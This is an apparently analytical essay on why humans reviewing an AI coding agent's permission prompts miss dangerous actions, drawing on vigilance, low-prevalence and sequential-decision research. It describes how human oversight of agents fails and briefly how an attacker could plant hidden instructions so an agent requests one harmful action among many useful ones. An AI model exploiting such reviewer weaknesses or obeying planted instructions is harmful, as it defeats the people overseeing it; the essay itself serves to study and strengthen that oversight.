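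In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) had participants classify every image in a stream as short or long in duration, so the researchers could tell a "no" from a failure to answer. Over time, participants' criterion became stricter, but their sensitivity (d′) did not change. They also failed to answer more often, but this did not account for the change in criterion.

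So the recent evidence favours a stricter criterion and more frequent lapses over a general loss of sensitivity. The studies aren't fully independent, though, because McCarley and Yamani contributed to several of them. Most of the tasks also involved judging the size, spacing or duration of simple images, whereas a person who approves agent actions has to work out what a line of text will do.

That programmer meets only one of Parasuraman's two conditions. Permission prompts arrive far more slowly than 24 a minute, which makes a loss of sensitivity less likely. But the programmer has to compare each command with a memory of what they asked for, and that memory may fade during a long task. If it does, an interface that restates the instruction beside the command, like the one Hossain and colleagues tested, should help more late in a session than early. Nobody has published a test of this.

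### Tasks closer to agent approval

Gyles, Yamani and McCarley gave people a task that depended on judgement rather than eyesight. They told participants to imagine they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds a new set of four three-digit numbers appeared, each showing the activity on one server. Malicious activity produced higher numbers on average, but its range overlapped with that of normal activity, so participants had to estimate the average of the four. One set in five was malicious, and the session lasted 12 minutes.

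Among the 180 people analysed, the hit rate was about one percentage point lower in the last four minutes than in the first four, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimated share of trials on which attention lapsed rose from 5% to 7%, and people became less likely to guess "malicious" during a lapse. But they also became better at estimating the averages, which offset some of the harm from these two changes.

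The result suggests that performance may decline less in reading and judging than in watching a pointer, at least over 12 minutes. Earlier experiments on judgement tasks had mixed results, and in one of them people improved with time when the rule for spotting a target was complicated. Lapses on this scale are much too small to explain what happened to Anthropic's testers. If lapses were the only cause, testers late in a session would have had to approve about 70% of prompts unread, even assuming that testers early in a session read everything.

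Lapses may be more common when people have to give the same response repeatedly. In a typical vigilance task the observer does nothing until a target appears, but a programmer reviewing an agent's actions clicks "yes" over and over and has to break the routine to refuse. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) discusses laboratory tasks with this structure, including one in which people press a key for every digit except 3. Performance on such tasks can drop within eight minutes. Some researchers argue that these tasks partly measure the ability to hold back a habitual response, which is a different skill from noticing the target. A programmer could therefore recognise a dangerous command just after clicking to approve it.

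A simulation of drone supervision was even closer to approval work, because software proposed each decision and a person confirmed or changed it. Each of the 131 student participants supervised four drones for two hours. In the harder of two surveillance tasks, the software marked certain tanks in a photograph as enemies, and the student decided whether to authorise a strike on them. The software was right 60% of the time for one group and about 87% for the other.

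With the less reliable software, students' accuracy on the tank task was fairly steady for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. With the more reliable software, the decline was milder and lasted about half an hour. On the easier task, counting green diamonds on a map, accuracy in the second hour was about the same as at the start or slightly lower.

The timing differs from the laboratory pattern, in which most of the decline comes in the first half hour. The decline may have come later because the students switched between several kinds of task. They could also see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, which may explain the late recovery. Students whose capacity was exhausted could not have recovered without rest, although extra effort might have made up for partial exhaustion.

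On the tank task, the students agreed with the software less often as time went on, even in the group where it was usually right. People fear that users approving an agent's actions will do the opposite. But this software made mistakes at least one time in eight, so the students were regularly reminded to distrust it. Users of a coding agent whose requests are nearly always harmless get few such reminders. The students also left more images unexamined after 45 minutes, whereas an interface that waits for an answer doesn't let users skip a request that way.

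### Habituation to the prompt

Habituation depends on what a person has seen as well as how long they have worked. Jane Mackworth proposed in the late 1960s that habituation caused the vigilance decrement. In 1975 Michael Posner suggested that when items come quickly, the brain becomes less efficient at processing anything that resembles the repeated item, and that when they come slowly, the main problem is a loss of general alertness.

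Posner's evidence was a graph that combined detection rates from a visual task with brain responses to sounds from a separate experiment. Both were higher at longer intervals between items, but that doesn't show that one caused the other.

Research on computer security warnings gives better evidence. Vance, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes as they looked at warnings over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined with repetition and recovered only partly between days. It declined much less when the warnings' appearance varied.

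The same researchers then ran a three-week field experiment in which people installed apps on their own phones and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. People heeded the warnings less and less as time went on. Those whose warnings changed in appearance also became less careful, but more slowly, and still heeded most warnings at the end.

These results matter for agent approval because the permission prompt looks nearly the same whether the command is `npm test` or the deletion of a colleague's work. They also suggest that inattention to the prompt can build up over weeks, so someone who starts work fresh on a Monday may already have stopped reading it. A vigilance experiment that lasts an hour or two can't detect this buildup, and neither can a comparison of early and late prompts within one session.

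Changing the prompt's appearance can bring the reader's eyes back to it, but it doesn't tell them what `python3 setup.py` will do. If the appearance changes at random, the reader may also learn that the changes mean nothing. If it changes only for commands that software considers risky, the reader is responding partly to the software's judgement, so any improvement would not be due to reduced habituation alone.

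### Evidence from hospitals

Breast screening in England provides a test on real work, with skilled readers and a rare target. Two specialists independently examine each woman's X-rays, in batches. If both read a batch in the same order, they will be most tired for the same women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of using the same vs different order for second readings*, therefore had the two readers of some batches work in opposite orders. If readers miss more cancers late in a batch, pairs working in opposite orders should find more cancers overall, because when one reader sees a woman's X-rays late in the batch, the other sees them early.

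The trial ran for a year and covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers at 46 centres. Whether the two readers used the same order or opposite orders made no difference to the cancer detection rate. Centres recalled 4.14% of women for further tests with opposite orders and 4.17% with the same order, according to HealthManagement (2016). The readers disagreed about 3.43% of women in one group and 3.48% in the other. There was also no sign that detection fell with time on task.

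The rate at which individual readers recalled women did fall, by more than a quarter over the first 40 cases, while their cancer detection stayed constant, The ASCO Post reported. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. CLAHRC WM, a health research collaboration in the English West Midlands, suggests two reasons why detection did not decline: experienced specialists may be less prone to losing vigilance, or the loss may take the form of a higher threshold for recall.

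A higher threshold can't fully explain the change, because readers who had only become stricter would have missed more cancers. The same hit rate with fewer false alarms means that d′ rose, and by the formulas c rose half as much. The readers apparently got better at the task as they settled into a batch.

This is strong evidence that a vigilance decrement isn't inevitable when people review rare dangers. How far it applies to agent approval depends on the reviewer. Screening specialists have long training, and examining images is their only task while they do it. A dedicated reviewer of agent actions might come to resemble them, but a programmer who wants to get on with a task does not. NIHR Evidence's *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time* limits the conclusion to screening programmes in which two people read each image separately, whereas most agent actions have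 only one human reviewer.

Decision fatigue is the related idea that making decisions wears people down, so they increasingly choose whatever is easiest. For an agent's user, the easiest choice is to approve. Much of the evidence for the idea comes from records that show decisions changing over a working day, but the cases may change over the day too. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (2025) tested the idea on nurses who judged how urgently callers to a medical telephone line needed care, and found no evidence of the predicted change in their judgements. Designers should therefore not assume that a reviewer can make only a fixed number of good decisions a day.

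### After a break, a new format or a change in prevalence

The explanations lead to different predictions about what would restore a reviewer's hit rate. No experiment on agent approval has tested them.

| Cause of the decline | After a break | After a change of prompt format | After dangerous actions become more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhausted capacity | Sensitivity recovers | No recovery, unless the new format is easier to read | No recovery |
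| Wandering attention | Fewer lapses | Fewer lapses while the format is new | Fewer lapses, if the reviewer notices the dangers |
| Stricter criterion | Little change | Little change | More refusals of both dangerous and harmless actions |
| Habituation | Partial recovery | Recovery without any rest | Little change if the prompts look the same |

Breaks are the best-supported way to limit the decline. Mackworth's participants recovered fully after a half-hour break, and in a 1958 experiment a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. These results are hard to explain if observers have only learned how rare targets are, because a rest gives them no new information about that. Exhaustion could explain the results, but the telephone message revived Mackworth's participants without giving them any rest, which suggests that their attention or effort had slackened.

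The kind of break may matter too. In a test of interruptions during a visual monitoring task, people who rested did best afterwards, people who carried on did worst, and people who switched to a different task had mixed results. A programmer who writes code between approval prompts is switching tasks, which may give some relief, but probably not as much as resting.

To test whether habituation lowers scrutiny, an experimenter could give one reviewer a new prompt design and another a rest. If the new design restores the hit rate straight away and the rest does little, habituation is the likely cause. The old and new designs would have to contain the same information, since a design that explains the command better could help even a reviewer who had never become habituated. The test would also have to run for several weeks, because any new design may briefly regain a reviewer's wandering attention.

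A change in prevalence should mainly affect the criterion. In 1969 Alan Baddeley and W. P. Colquhoun showed people rows of six disks and asked them to report any row with one slightly larger disk. Such rows made up 2% to 36% of the total. Over the session people's criterion became stricter, especially when targets were rare, while their d′ did not change. If agent approval works the same way, a reviewer whose queue contained a larger share of dangerous actions would stay more willing to refuse, but would also refuse more harmless actions.

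The adjustment could be slow. In several experiments, people who had trained with frequent targets later detected more than people who had trained with rare ones, regardless of the target rate in the test. Someone who has approved harmless commands for months may stay reluctant to refuse for some time after an agent becomes more dangerous. They may also underestimate the change, because they often never find out that an action they approved was dangerous, and so they judge how common danger is only from the cases they caught.

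## Why are rare problems missed even by fresh reviewers?

Even a rested reviewer can miss dangerous actions just because they are rare. The psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. People looked for tools against a noisy background, with a tool in 50%, 10% or 1% of the images, and they missed a larger share of the tools when tools were rarer (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that lowering the prevalence alone has since raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40% or more in a wide range of tasks.

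Expectations alone can make people miss problems, even if they haven't first sat through hundreds of harmless items. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) describes an experiment in which every picture contained a target. The experimenters told people either that a picture held "one or two" targets or that it held "up to two". People who heard "up to two" made more errors because they sometimes decided that a picture held no target.

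### When to stop looking and how much evidence to demand

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) report in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* that rarity affects two separate decisions. Someone searching an X-ray for weapons decides whether each object looks enough like a weapon to report, which depends on their criterion. If they haven't found one yet, they also decide whether to keep looking, which depends on their quitting threshold. When weapons are rare, people demand more evidence and give up sooner.

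Wolfe and Van Wert varied the prevalence of targets smoothly over 1,000 trials. People's criterion for reporting a target followed the prevalence, as did the time they took to answer that no target was present. Their sensitivity and the time they took to report a target did not change. The criterion lagged slightly behind the prevalence, which suggested that people were relying on the last two or three dozen trials.

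The quitting threshold matters most to an agent's user when a request is long. A proposed edit may run to 300 lines, and the harmful command in a chain of shell commands may be the last one. A user who expects nothing bad may stop reading halfway and miss the dangerous part. But prompt 9 in the invoice example, which deletes two branches from the server, fits on one line. A programmer who approves it may well have read all of it and decided that it didn't look dangerous enough to refuse.

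Researchers disagree about how much early quitting contributes. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects it as the explanation for the effect in dynamic search, where the display changes as people look. Hadjipanayi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the low-prevalence effect appeared even though people could not stop early and were very unlikely to press the wrong key by accident. So forcing reviewers to scroll to the end of a request would probably not be enough to keep them from missing rare problems.

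### Evidence from 62 comparisons

Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compared a condition in which 1–30% of trials had a target with one in which 40–60% did. People's criterion, c, was much stricter when targets were rare, with a Hedges' g of −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). Hedges' g measures the difference in units of the standard deviation of people's scores, so this does not mean that c itself rose by 1.80. Psychologists usually call a g of 0.8 large. The figure is negative because the researchers subtracted the low-prevalence value from the medium-prevalence one.

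People could tell targets from other things about as well when targets were rare as when they were common (difference in sensitivity g = 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37), but they reported a smaller share of the rare targets.

The shift was larger in studies that told people after every trial whether they had been right. The estimated difference from studies without feedback was −0.969, but the interval ran from −1.86 to −0.08, so the true difference could be small. The two groups of studies may also have differed in other ways. Feedback at the end of each block made no clear difference, but all six estimates of its effect came from one publication.

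The shift also grew by 0.054 for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. At that rate, a fall from 50% to 2% would produce a shift about 1.2 larger than a fall from 50% to 25%. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices.

The average shift of −1.80 may be too large. Less precise studies, which are usually the smaller ones, reported larger shifts. That can happen when small studies are published only if their results are striking, but Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the tasks are more likely to be the cause. They expect the result of a future study to fall between −3.50 and −0.10, so they are much surer of the effect's direction than of its size. Missing data also weaken the analysis, which covered fewer than half of the about 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

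Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets on 2–5% of trials, and few went below 1%. Dangerous requests from a coding agent may well be rarer than that. A game in which players looked for 78 illegal items gives some idea of how well people detect such rare targets. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

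These figures concern the frequency of particular items, not of illegal items as a whole. The same distinction could matter for agents. If one request in 100 is dangerous but only one in 10,000 would delete a colleague's branch, a reviewer may be ready for the usual dangers and still miss the request to delete the branch.

### How strict should a reviewer be?

A stricter criterion for refusing requests can be reasonable. If danger is rare enough, a reviewer who refuses every slightly suspicious request will block a lot of useful work for each danger they catch. Signal detection theory can be used to calculate the cutoff that minimizes the total loss from missed dangers and blocked work.

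Let p be the prevalence, and let x be the impression of danger that an action makes on the reviewer. The likelihood ratio, L(x), is how many times more likely a dangerous action is to make that impression than a harmless one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the action is dangerous are:

odds = L(x) × p/(1 − p)

Refusing is the cheaper choice, on average, when these odds multiplied by the cost of a miss exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranging this gives a simple rule, which is to refuse when L(x) is greater than β:

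β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of false alarm / cost of miss)

When β is 1, the reviewer refuses any action whose impression is more typical of dangerous actions than of harmless ones. If the two bell curves have equal width and zero is halfway between their peaks, L(x) = e^(d′x), so the best cutoff is c = (ln β)/d′.

Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm and the reviewer's d′ is 2. The best β is then 999/100, or about 10, and c is 2.30/2, or 1.15. This gives z(H) = 1 − 1.15 = −0.15 and z(F) = −1 − 1.15 = −2.15. A reviewer who makes the best possible use of their impressions therefore stops only 44% of dangerous actions and 1.6% of harmless ones. With β at 1, they would stop 84% of dangerous actions and 16% of harmless ones.

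The stricter cutoff is better because harmless actions are so numerous. In a queue of 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, the reviewer with β at 1 would miss 16 dangerous actions and refuse about 15,850 harmless ones. The stricter reviewer would miss 56 and refuse about 1,570. If a miss does as much harm as 100 false alarms, the first reviewer's errors do as much harm as about 17,400 false alarms, and the stricter reviewer's as much as about 7,200. Approving everything unread would do as much harm as 10,000 false alarms, which is less than review with β at 1. Under these assumptions, it is rational to miss some dangerous actions, and training that only made reviewers more suspicious could do more harm than good.

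The result depends heavily on how bad a miss is. The table keeps the prevalence at one in 1,000 and d′ at 2.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Dangerous actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 56% |

If refusing a harmless request wastes a minute and losing a branch wastes a colleague's 40-hour week, a miss wastes 2,400 times as much time as a false alarm. The best cutoff would then stop 92% of such dangers and 29% of harmless requests, but few programmers would put up with refusing that many harmless requests. They may also give a miss less weight than this, because a false alarm delays their own work while the deleted branch belongs to someone else.

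Greater sensitivity would reduce both misses and false alarms. If β stayed at about 10, raising d′ from 2 to 3 would lift the best hit rate from 44% to 77% and lower the false alarm rate from 1.6% to 1.2%.

Under the formula, reviewers should rarely miss an obvious danger. With the same prevalence and the same weight on each kind of error, a reviewer with a d′ of 4 should still stop 92% of dangerous actions. Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands for its experiment, and its testers refused only 13.6% of them. A rational reluctance to refuse commands can't easily explain that, unless the testers thought that approving would do little harm. They may not have been reading closely enough to notice the danger.

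The calculation also treats the reviewer's impression of a request as fixed. In practice, a reviewer can open the script that a command will run, which takes time but raises d′, their ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. When danger is rare, nearly all of that time is spent on harmless requests, so it can be sensible to stop looking early as well as to require more evidence before flagging a request.

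People respond to a target's value, but less strongly than to its frequency. Hadjipanayi and colleagues had online participants search for three targets that differed in how often they appeared. When the rarer targets earned more points, the low-prevalence effect was smaller than when all three earned the same, but prevalence still had more influence than reward. Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether rewards help at all.

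### When rarity makes people refuse more

Some experiments have found the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed students 1,000 dots in shades from purple to blue and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. Those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The researchers named this widening of a category prevalence-induced concept change. It occurred even when they warned students that blue dots would become rarer or paid them to be consistent.

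Another experiment in the series is more like agent approval, because people had to approve or reject written requests. Levari and colleagues asked 84 students to act as members of a research ethics board and judge 240 short proposals for experiments, with no time limit. Other people had rated the proposals in advance. One clearly ethical proposal asked volunteers to list cities they would like to visit. An ambiguous one gave volunteers a plant as a remedy for itching, when it would actually make them itch.

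For half of the students, the share of unethical proposals stayed at a third. For the other half, it fell in steps from a third to about 4%, and these students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals at the end than at the start. The first group's standards did not change.

If a company installed a filter that removed the most obviously dangerous commands before review, a reviewer who behaved like these students would refuse more of the remaining ambiguous commands, perhaps including `rm -rf dist/`. They would raise more false alarms and miss fewer mild dangers.

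But the students had seen many unethical proposals before their share fell, so they had an earlier standard to depart from. A programmer whose agent has always been nearly harmless hasn't had that experience. Concept change therefore seems more likely after a new filter is added than in ordinary use of a coding agent.

### How feedback changes the direction

Feedback can determine which way people's criterion moves. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had people judge blue and purple dots. Participants were told whether each answer was right in one condition but not in the other. In both conditions, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the color range. That share then dropped without warning to 10% for the next 400 dots.

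After blue dots became less common, the 51 people analysed called fewer dots blue when they had feedback, as the low-prevalence effect predicts, but more dots blue when they didn't. A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar results, except that people who did the task with feedback first did not widen their category when they later worked without it.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with feedback keep track of their errors, while people without it can keep track only of their answers. For example, suppose someone with a d′ of 2 and a neutral cutoff judges 100 items.

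| | 50 targets | 10 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 8 | 2 |
| False alarms | 8 | 14 |
| "Yes" answers | 50 | 23 |

With feedback, this person would learn that nearly all their errors are now false alarms, and might become stricter in response. Without feedback, they would notice only that they say "yes" less than half as often as before. They might conclude that they had become too strict, and start to say "yes" to weaker cases.

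A moving cutoff doesn't explain all the misses. When targets were rare and people had feedback, they missed even some of the bluest dots, which were not ambiguous. They also answered slightly faster, so haste may have caused some of these misses. A hurried reviewer approving agent actions could similarly miss an obviously dangerous command.

Wolfe tested the explanation with pictures of skin lesions. More than 800 volunteers, many of them medical students, used a phone app to label each picture as a cancer or a harmless mole. With feedback, people were stricter about calling a lesion cancerous when 20% of the pictures showed cancer than when 50% did. Without feedback, c, the measure of strictness, was 0.31 at low prevalence and 0.34 at high prevalence. This slight shift is in the direction of concept change, but it could be due to chance.

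Feedback also made the low-prevalence effect worse when people compared a face with the photograph on an identity card. Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020), in *You shall not pass*, found that feedback affected both people's criterion and their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell a match from a mismatch. This is an exception to the usual finding that rarity doesn't affect sensitivity.

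Removing feedback does not reliably produce concept change in search tasks. Caruso and colleagues describe a road-hazard experiment in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only with feedback, but people without feedback did not widen their idea of a hazard enough to count as concept change. They report a similar result from *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), in which neither novices nor experts reliably shifted their criterion without feedback. Fingerprint examiners working without feedback showed neither the low-prevalence effect nor concept change, even though they were matching prints rather than searching a scene.

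The meta-analysis suggests that a smaller low-prevalence effect often remains without feedback. If the average shift is −1.80 and feedback adds about −0.97, the average shift in studies without feedback must still be roughly −0.8 or more towards strictness.

A newer experiment is a partial exception. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T on either 80% or 20% of trials. The 98 people who received no feedback did not miss a larger share of targets at low prevalence, but they made more false alarms. Cox interprets this as concept change, but a wider category should also have reduced misses, and misses did not reliably fall. By the signal detection formulas, an unchanged hit rate with more false alarms means lower sensitivity as well as a looser criterion.

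### What agent reviewers learn from their decisions

Reviewers of agent actions seldom learn of their misses, but unlike the people who received no feedback, they do get some information, and most of it favours approval. If a programmer refuses a harmless command, the work stops and the mistake soon becomes obvious. If they approve it, the agent carries on and the tests pass. If they approve a dangerous command, often nothing seems to happen. When the command deletes someone's branch, for example, the owner may not look for it until the following week, and may never find out who approved the deletion.

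A programmer reviewing an agent's actions learns of false alarms and successful approvals but few misses. By Lyu and colleagues' reasoning, this should lead them to require more evidence before refusing an action. An experiment by Han and Dobbins, which Wolfe describes, comes close to testing this. When the researchers told people that some of their misses had been correct answers, they became more reluctant to report a target. Programmers may likewise take a mistaken approval to be correct if it causes no visible trouble.

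A dedicated reviewer may also hear mainly about false alarms, because people will complain when their agents are blocked. An auditor who reads finished logs and never learns what happened next is closest to the condition without feedback. It is unclear from the evidence whether rare problems would make auditors stricter, looser or neither. The form of the material may also matter, because judging a one-line command resembles judging a single dot, where concept change is easier to produce, whereas finding one bad step in a long log is a search.

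These are inferences from tasks with complete feedback or none. Lyu and colleagues noted that no one had tested the effects of delayed or incomplete feedback in tasks like theirs, and people who approve agent actions nearly always get feedback that is delayed or incomplete.

Feedback can also make people more willing to report a target if they receive it while targets are common. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes to the task meant to reduce misses, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that worked was adding short bursts of frequent targets with feedback between longer blocks of rare targets without it. This also produced more false alarms, as a looser criterion would. Probe items, which are known dangers planted in the queue, could supply some of the feedback on misses that people reviewing agent actions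 lack.

### Rare attacks in an inbox

The closest experiment on rare dangers in text is *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), in which people did simulated clerical work involving 300 emails with sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails. They were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell more and more steeply as attacks became rarer.

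The experiment was small, with 33 students according to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019). Each student in the 1% group received only three attacks, so if the three groups were equal in size, that group's result rests on 33 attacks. The attackers' higher success rate also doesn't show, by itself, whether people had become stricter about what they counted as an attack or less able to recognise one.

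The result is in the opposite direction from that of the ethics-board experiment, although both used written material. The email task is the better guide to what a programmer will do, despite its size, because it is closer to everyday agent approval in two ways. The clerical workers had a job to finish, as a programmer with a coding agent does, while the students on the ethics board only had to judge proposals. The clerical workers also met attacks at a fixed rate, whereas the students saw unethical proposals become rarer.

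Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which people become more likely to miss the remaining attacks as software removes more of them. The number of misses can still fall even though the miss rate rises. Suppose 100 attacks reach a person who misses 10% of them, and ten succeed. If a filter then stops 90 of the 100 and the person's miss rate rises to 40%, only four succeed. More attacks would succeed with the filter than without it only if the miss rate rose by a larger factor than the number of attacks reaching the person fell.

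An attacker could exploit the effect. Sawyer and Hancock consider attackers who keep their attacks rare so that the person fails even when the software works as designed. Someone who plants hidden instructions for a coding agent could do the same by asking for one harmful action in a long run of useful ones.

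## Does the previous decision pull the next one?

A reviewer's last verdict may affect the next one, whatever the two actions contain. Asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires are slightly less likely to repeat the decision they have just made, while people who rate translations tend to give ratings closer to their previous one. Nobody has published a test on people who approve agent actions. These reviewers are unusual in approving nearly every action, so any effect would have to come mainly from long runs of approvals.

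### Judges, loan officers and umpires

People who see a coin land on heads several times often feel that tails is due. This mistake, the gambler's fallacy, comes from expecting even a short random sequence to look balanced. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) looked for its effects in professional work. After granting one asylum application, a judge who makes this mistake will expect the next case to be weaker before hearing any of it.

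The asylum data cover 150,357 decisions by 357 US immigration judges from 1985 to 2013. Each court assigns cases at random to its judges, who take them in order of arrival, so weak cases should not follow strong ones more often than by chance. A wave of strong cases, such as claims from refugees of a new war, would make neighbouring decisions more alike and hide any tendency to alternate. The researchers adjusted for each judge's usual grant rate and last five decisions, and for recent decisions by other judges in the same court.

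Judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a grant than after a denial. The difference rose to 1.1 points when the researchers left out judges who granted or denied nearly everything. It reached 3.3 points when the two cases were also on the same day and of the same type (either both applicants had come forward themselves or the government had started both cases). An effect of that size would have changed about 1.6% of decisions.

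In an experiment in India, the loan officers approved or rejected six real past applications per session in random order. Officers who earned the same amount for approving a bad loan as for approving a good one were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application if they had approved the one before. The difference was 23 points among those who approved between 30% and 70% of loans in other sessions. When pay depended on accuracy, the difference was close to zero overall and 5 points for this middle group.

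Baseball umpires call a pitch a strike or a ball when the batter doesn't swing. A tracking system records where each pitch went, so wrong calls can be identified. Across about 1.5 million calls, umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if their previous call had been a strike, and 1.5 points less likely if the two pitches were consecutive. The effect was ten to fifteen times as large for pitches near the edge of the strike zone as for obvious ones.

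People were more likely to switch their answer after a streak of identical decisions. After granting two applications in a row, judges were 5.5 percentage points less likely to grant the next one than after denying two. The effect was about three times as large when consecutive applicants had the same nationality. It was smaller among experienced judges, and among loan officers who spent longer on the current file.

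Several of these conditions apply to agent approval. Prompts can arrive close together and look alike, and a programmer who wants to finish a task has little incentive to study each one. But judges who nearly always gave the same answer showed no tendency to alternate, and someone who approves 97% of prompts resembles them. The umpires' results suggest that the previous decision should matter most for ambiguous requests, such as a request to display a settings file that may contain passwords, and least for clearly dangerous ones.

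### Why contrast remains possible

Chen and colleagues could not rule out a contrast effect, in which a strong application makes the next one look weaker. Under the gambler's fallacy, the judge expects a weaker case before seeing it, while under contrast the judge compares the two cases after seeing both. Researchers can't tell from records of decisions which happened.

The researchers tried to separate the explanations by looking at the strength of the previous case. If contrast were the cause, an excellent application should hurt the next applicant more than a barely adequate one, even if the judge had granted both. For judges and loan officers, the strength of the previous case made no reliable difference once the researchers had accounted for the decision on it.

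This evidence only weakly favours the gambler's fallacy over a contrast effect. The measures of case strength were imprecise, and under the gambler's fallacy, a judge who is surer that the last case was good may also be surer that the next will be bad. Umpires were also slightly more likely to call a pitch a ball after an obvious strike, which fits a contrast effect.

Other explanations fit the evidence less well. Judges' most recent decision had an effect beyond that of the number of recent grants, but if they were trying to keep to a quota, only the number should matter, not the order. Umpires switched more after correct calls than after mistakes, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were making up for bad calls.

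### Measuring the effect

Researchers can look for an effect of the previous verdict with a regression, a formula that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result:

current label = β0 + β1 × previous label + β2 × true label

For agent approval, 1 could mean "approve" and 0 "refuse", with an expert's verdict as the true label. β0 is a baseline and β2 measures how closely the reviewer follows the expert. β1 is zero if the reviewer's previous decision has no effect on the next one. If β1 is −0.05, the reviewer is 5 percentage points less likely to approve after an approval than after a refusal, for actions with the same true label. A positive β1 means the reviewer tends to repeat the previous decision.

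Researchers who don't know which actions were actually dangerous could mistake good judgement for bias. An agent's dangerous actions may come in clusters, and a perfect reviewer would then refuse several in a row. Researchers must also allow for differences between reviewers. If Ana often refuses and Ben rarely does, their combined records will contain long runs of the same verdict even if neither reviewer's previous decision affects the next.

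Calculating each person's usual approval rate from the same short session creates the opposite problem. Suppose someone approves four of six requests, in random order. After an approval, three of the other five decisions are approvals, so the next request has a 60% chance of approval. After a refusal, four of the other five are approvals, so the chance is 80%, and the person seems to alternate even though the order is random. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues left the current decision out of a judge's usual rate and the whole current session out of a loan officer's.

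The same arithmetic raises a doubt about the loan experiment, because most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones. An officer who knew this would have been right to think a bad loan more likely after a good one. However, the researchers had told the officers that the loans were a random selection from a large pool. The officers also alternated least when accuracy paid, which is when those who had spotted the pattern should have used it most.

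Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, applied the regression to online workers who labelled text. Workers judged whether one sentence followed from another in one task, and which of two events happened first in a second. After excluding workers who gave the same answer every time, the researchers found a β1 of −0.19 for the sentence task and −0.51 for the event task. These figures are not percentage points, because the regression for two-choice tasks was based on odds. In the event task, a worker who had a 50% chance of giving a particular answer after the opposite answer would have only about a 37% chance of giving it after that same answer. In the sentence task, the chance would fall from 50% to 45%.

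When workers rated translations on a 100-point scale, a good translation raised the score of the next one and a bad translation lowered it. The effect was small for reliable workers (β1 = 0.030), and it fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item batch to 0.015 in the last third. Mathur and colleagues suggest that workers were still learning to use the scale at first. Among workers whose scores were poor enough for rejection, β1 was 0.192 and did not fade.

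Translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a highly rated translation than after a poorly rated one. The gap was still 0.12 when 15 workers' scores were averaged, because everyone saw a given batch in the same order. Two people who audit an agent's log in the same order could share this error, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right.

### Why the effect goes both ways

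The gambler's fallacy can explain why people alternate between two answers when they have an idea of the usual mix of answers. Anchoring can explain the translation ratings, since a worker unsure whether a translation deserves 60 or 70 may start from the last score and adjust too little. But people can also repeat their previous answer in two-choice tasks, so the number of possible answers doesn't determine whether the next decision moves toward the previous one or away from it.

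Treisman and Williams (1984), in *A Theory of Criterion Setting With an Application to Sequential Dependencies*, explain how one decision can make the same decision either more or less likely next time. They asked seven people to listen for a faint tone in noise. The tone was present every time at the same volume, though the listeners didn't know this. Six of the seven were more likely to report a tone if they had just reported one. The researchers then tested four other people with the tone secretly removed. Three of them were less likely to report a tone if they had just reported one.

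In their theory, a person begins with a long-term criterion based on experience, and two short-term processes then adjust it. Things in the world tend to persist, and the tracking process relies on this. A predator that has just glimpsed prey has reason to expect another glimpse, so its criterion should fall, then rise after a period with no sightings. Tracking therefore makes people repeat their last answer.

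The stabilising process keeps the criterion where a person's answers carry the most information. Someone who always says "no" conveys nothing, so the process moves the criterion back towards the level of recent impressions, which makes the other answer more likely. This could explain the results when no tone was played, because the researchers had told the listeners to expect one about half the time.

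Another experiment mixed trials with and without a tone. The listener's previous answer affected the next one, but whether the previous trial had contained a tone made no detectable difference. This is direct evidence that a verdict can influence the next one separately from the item that prompted it.

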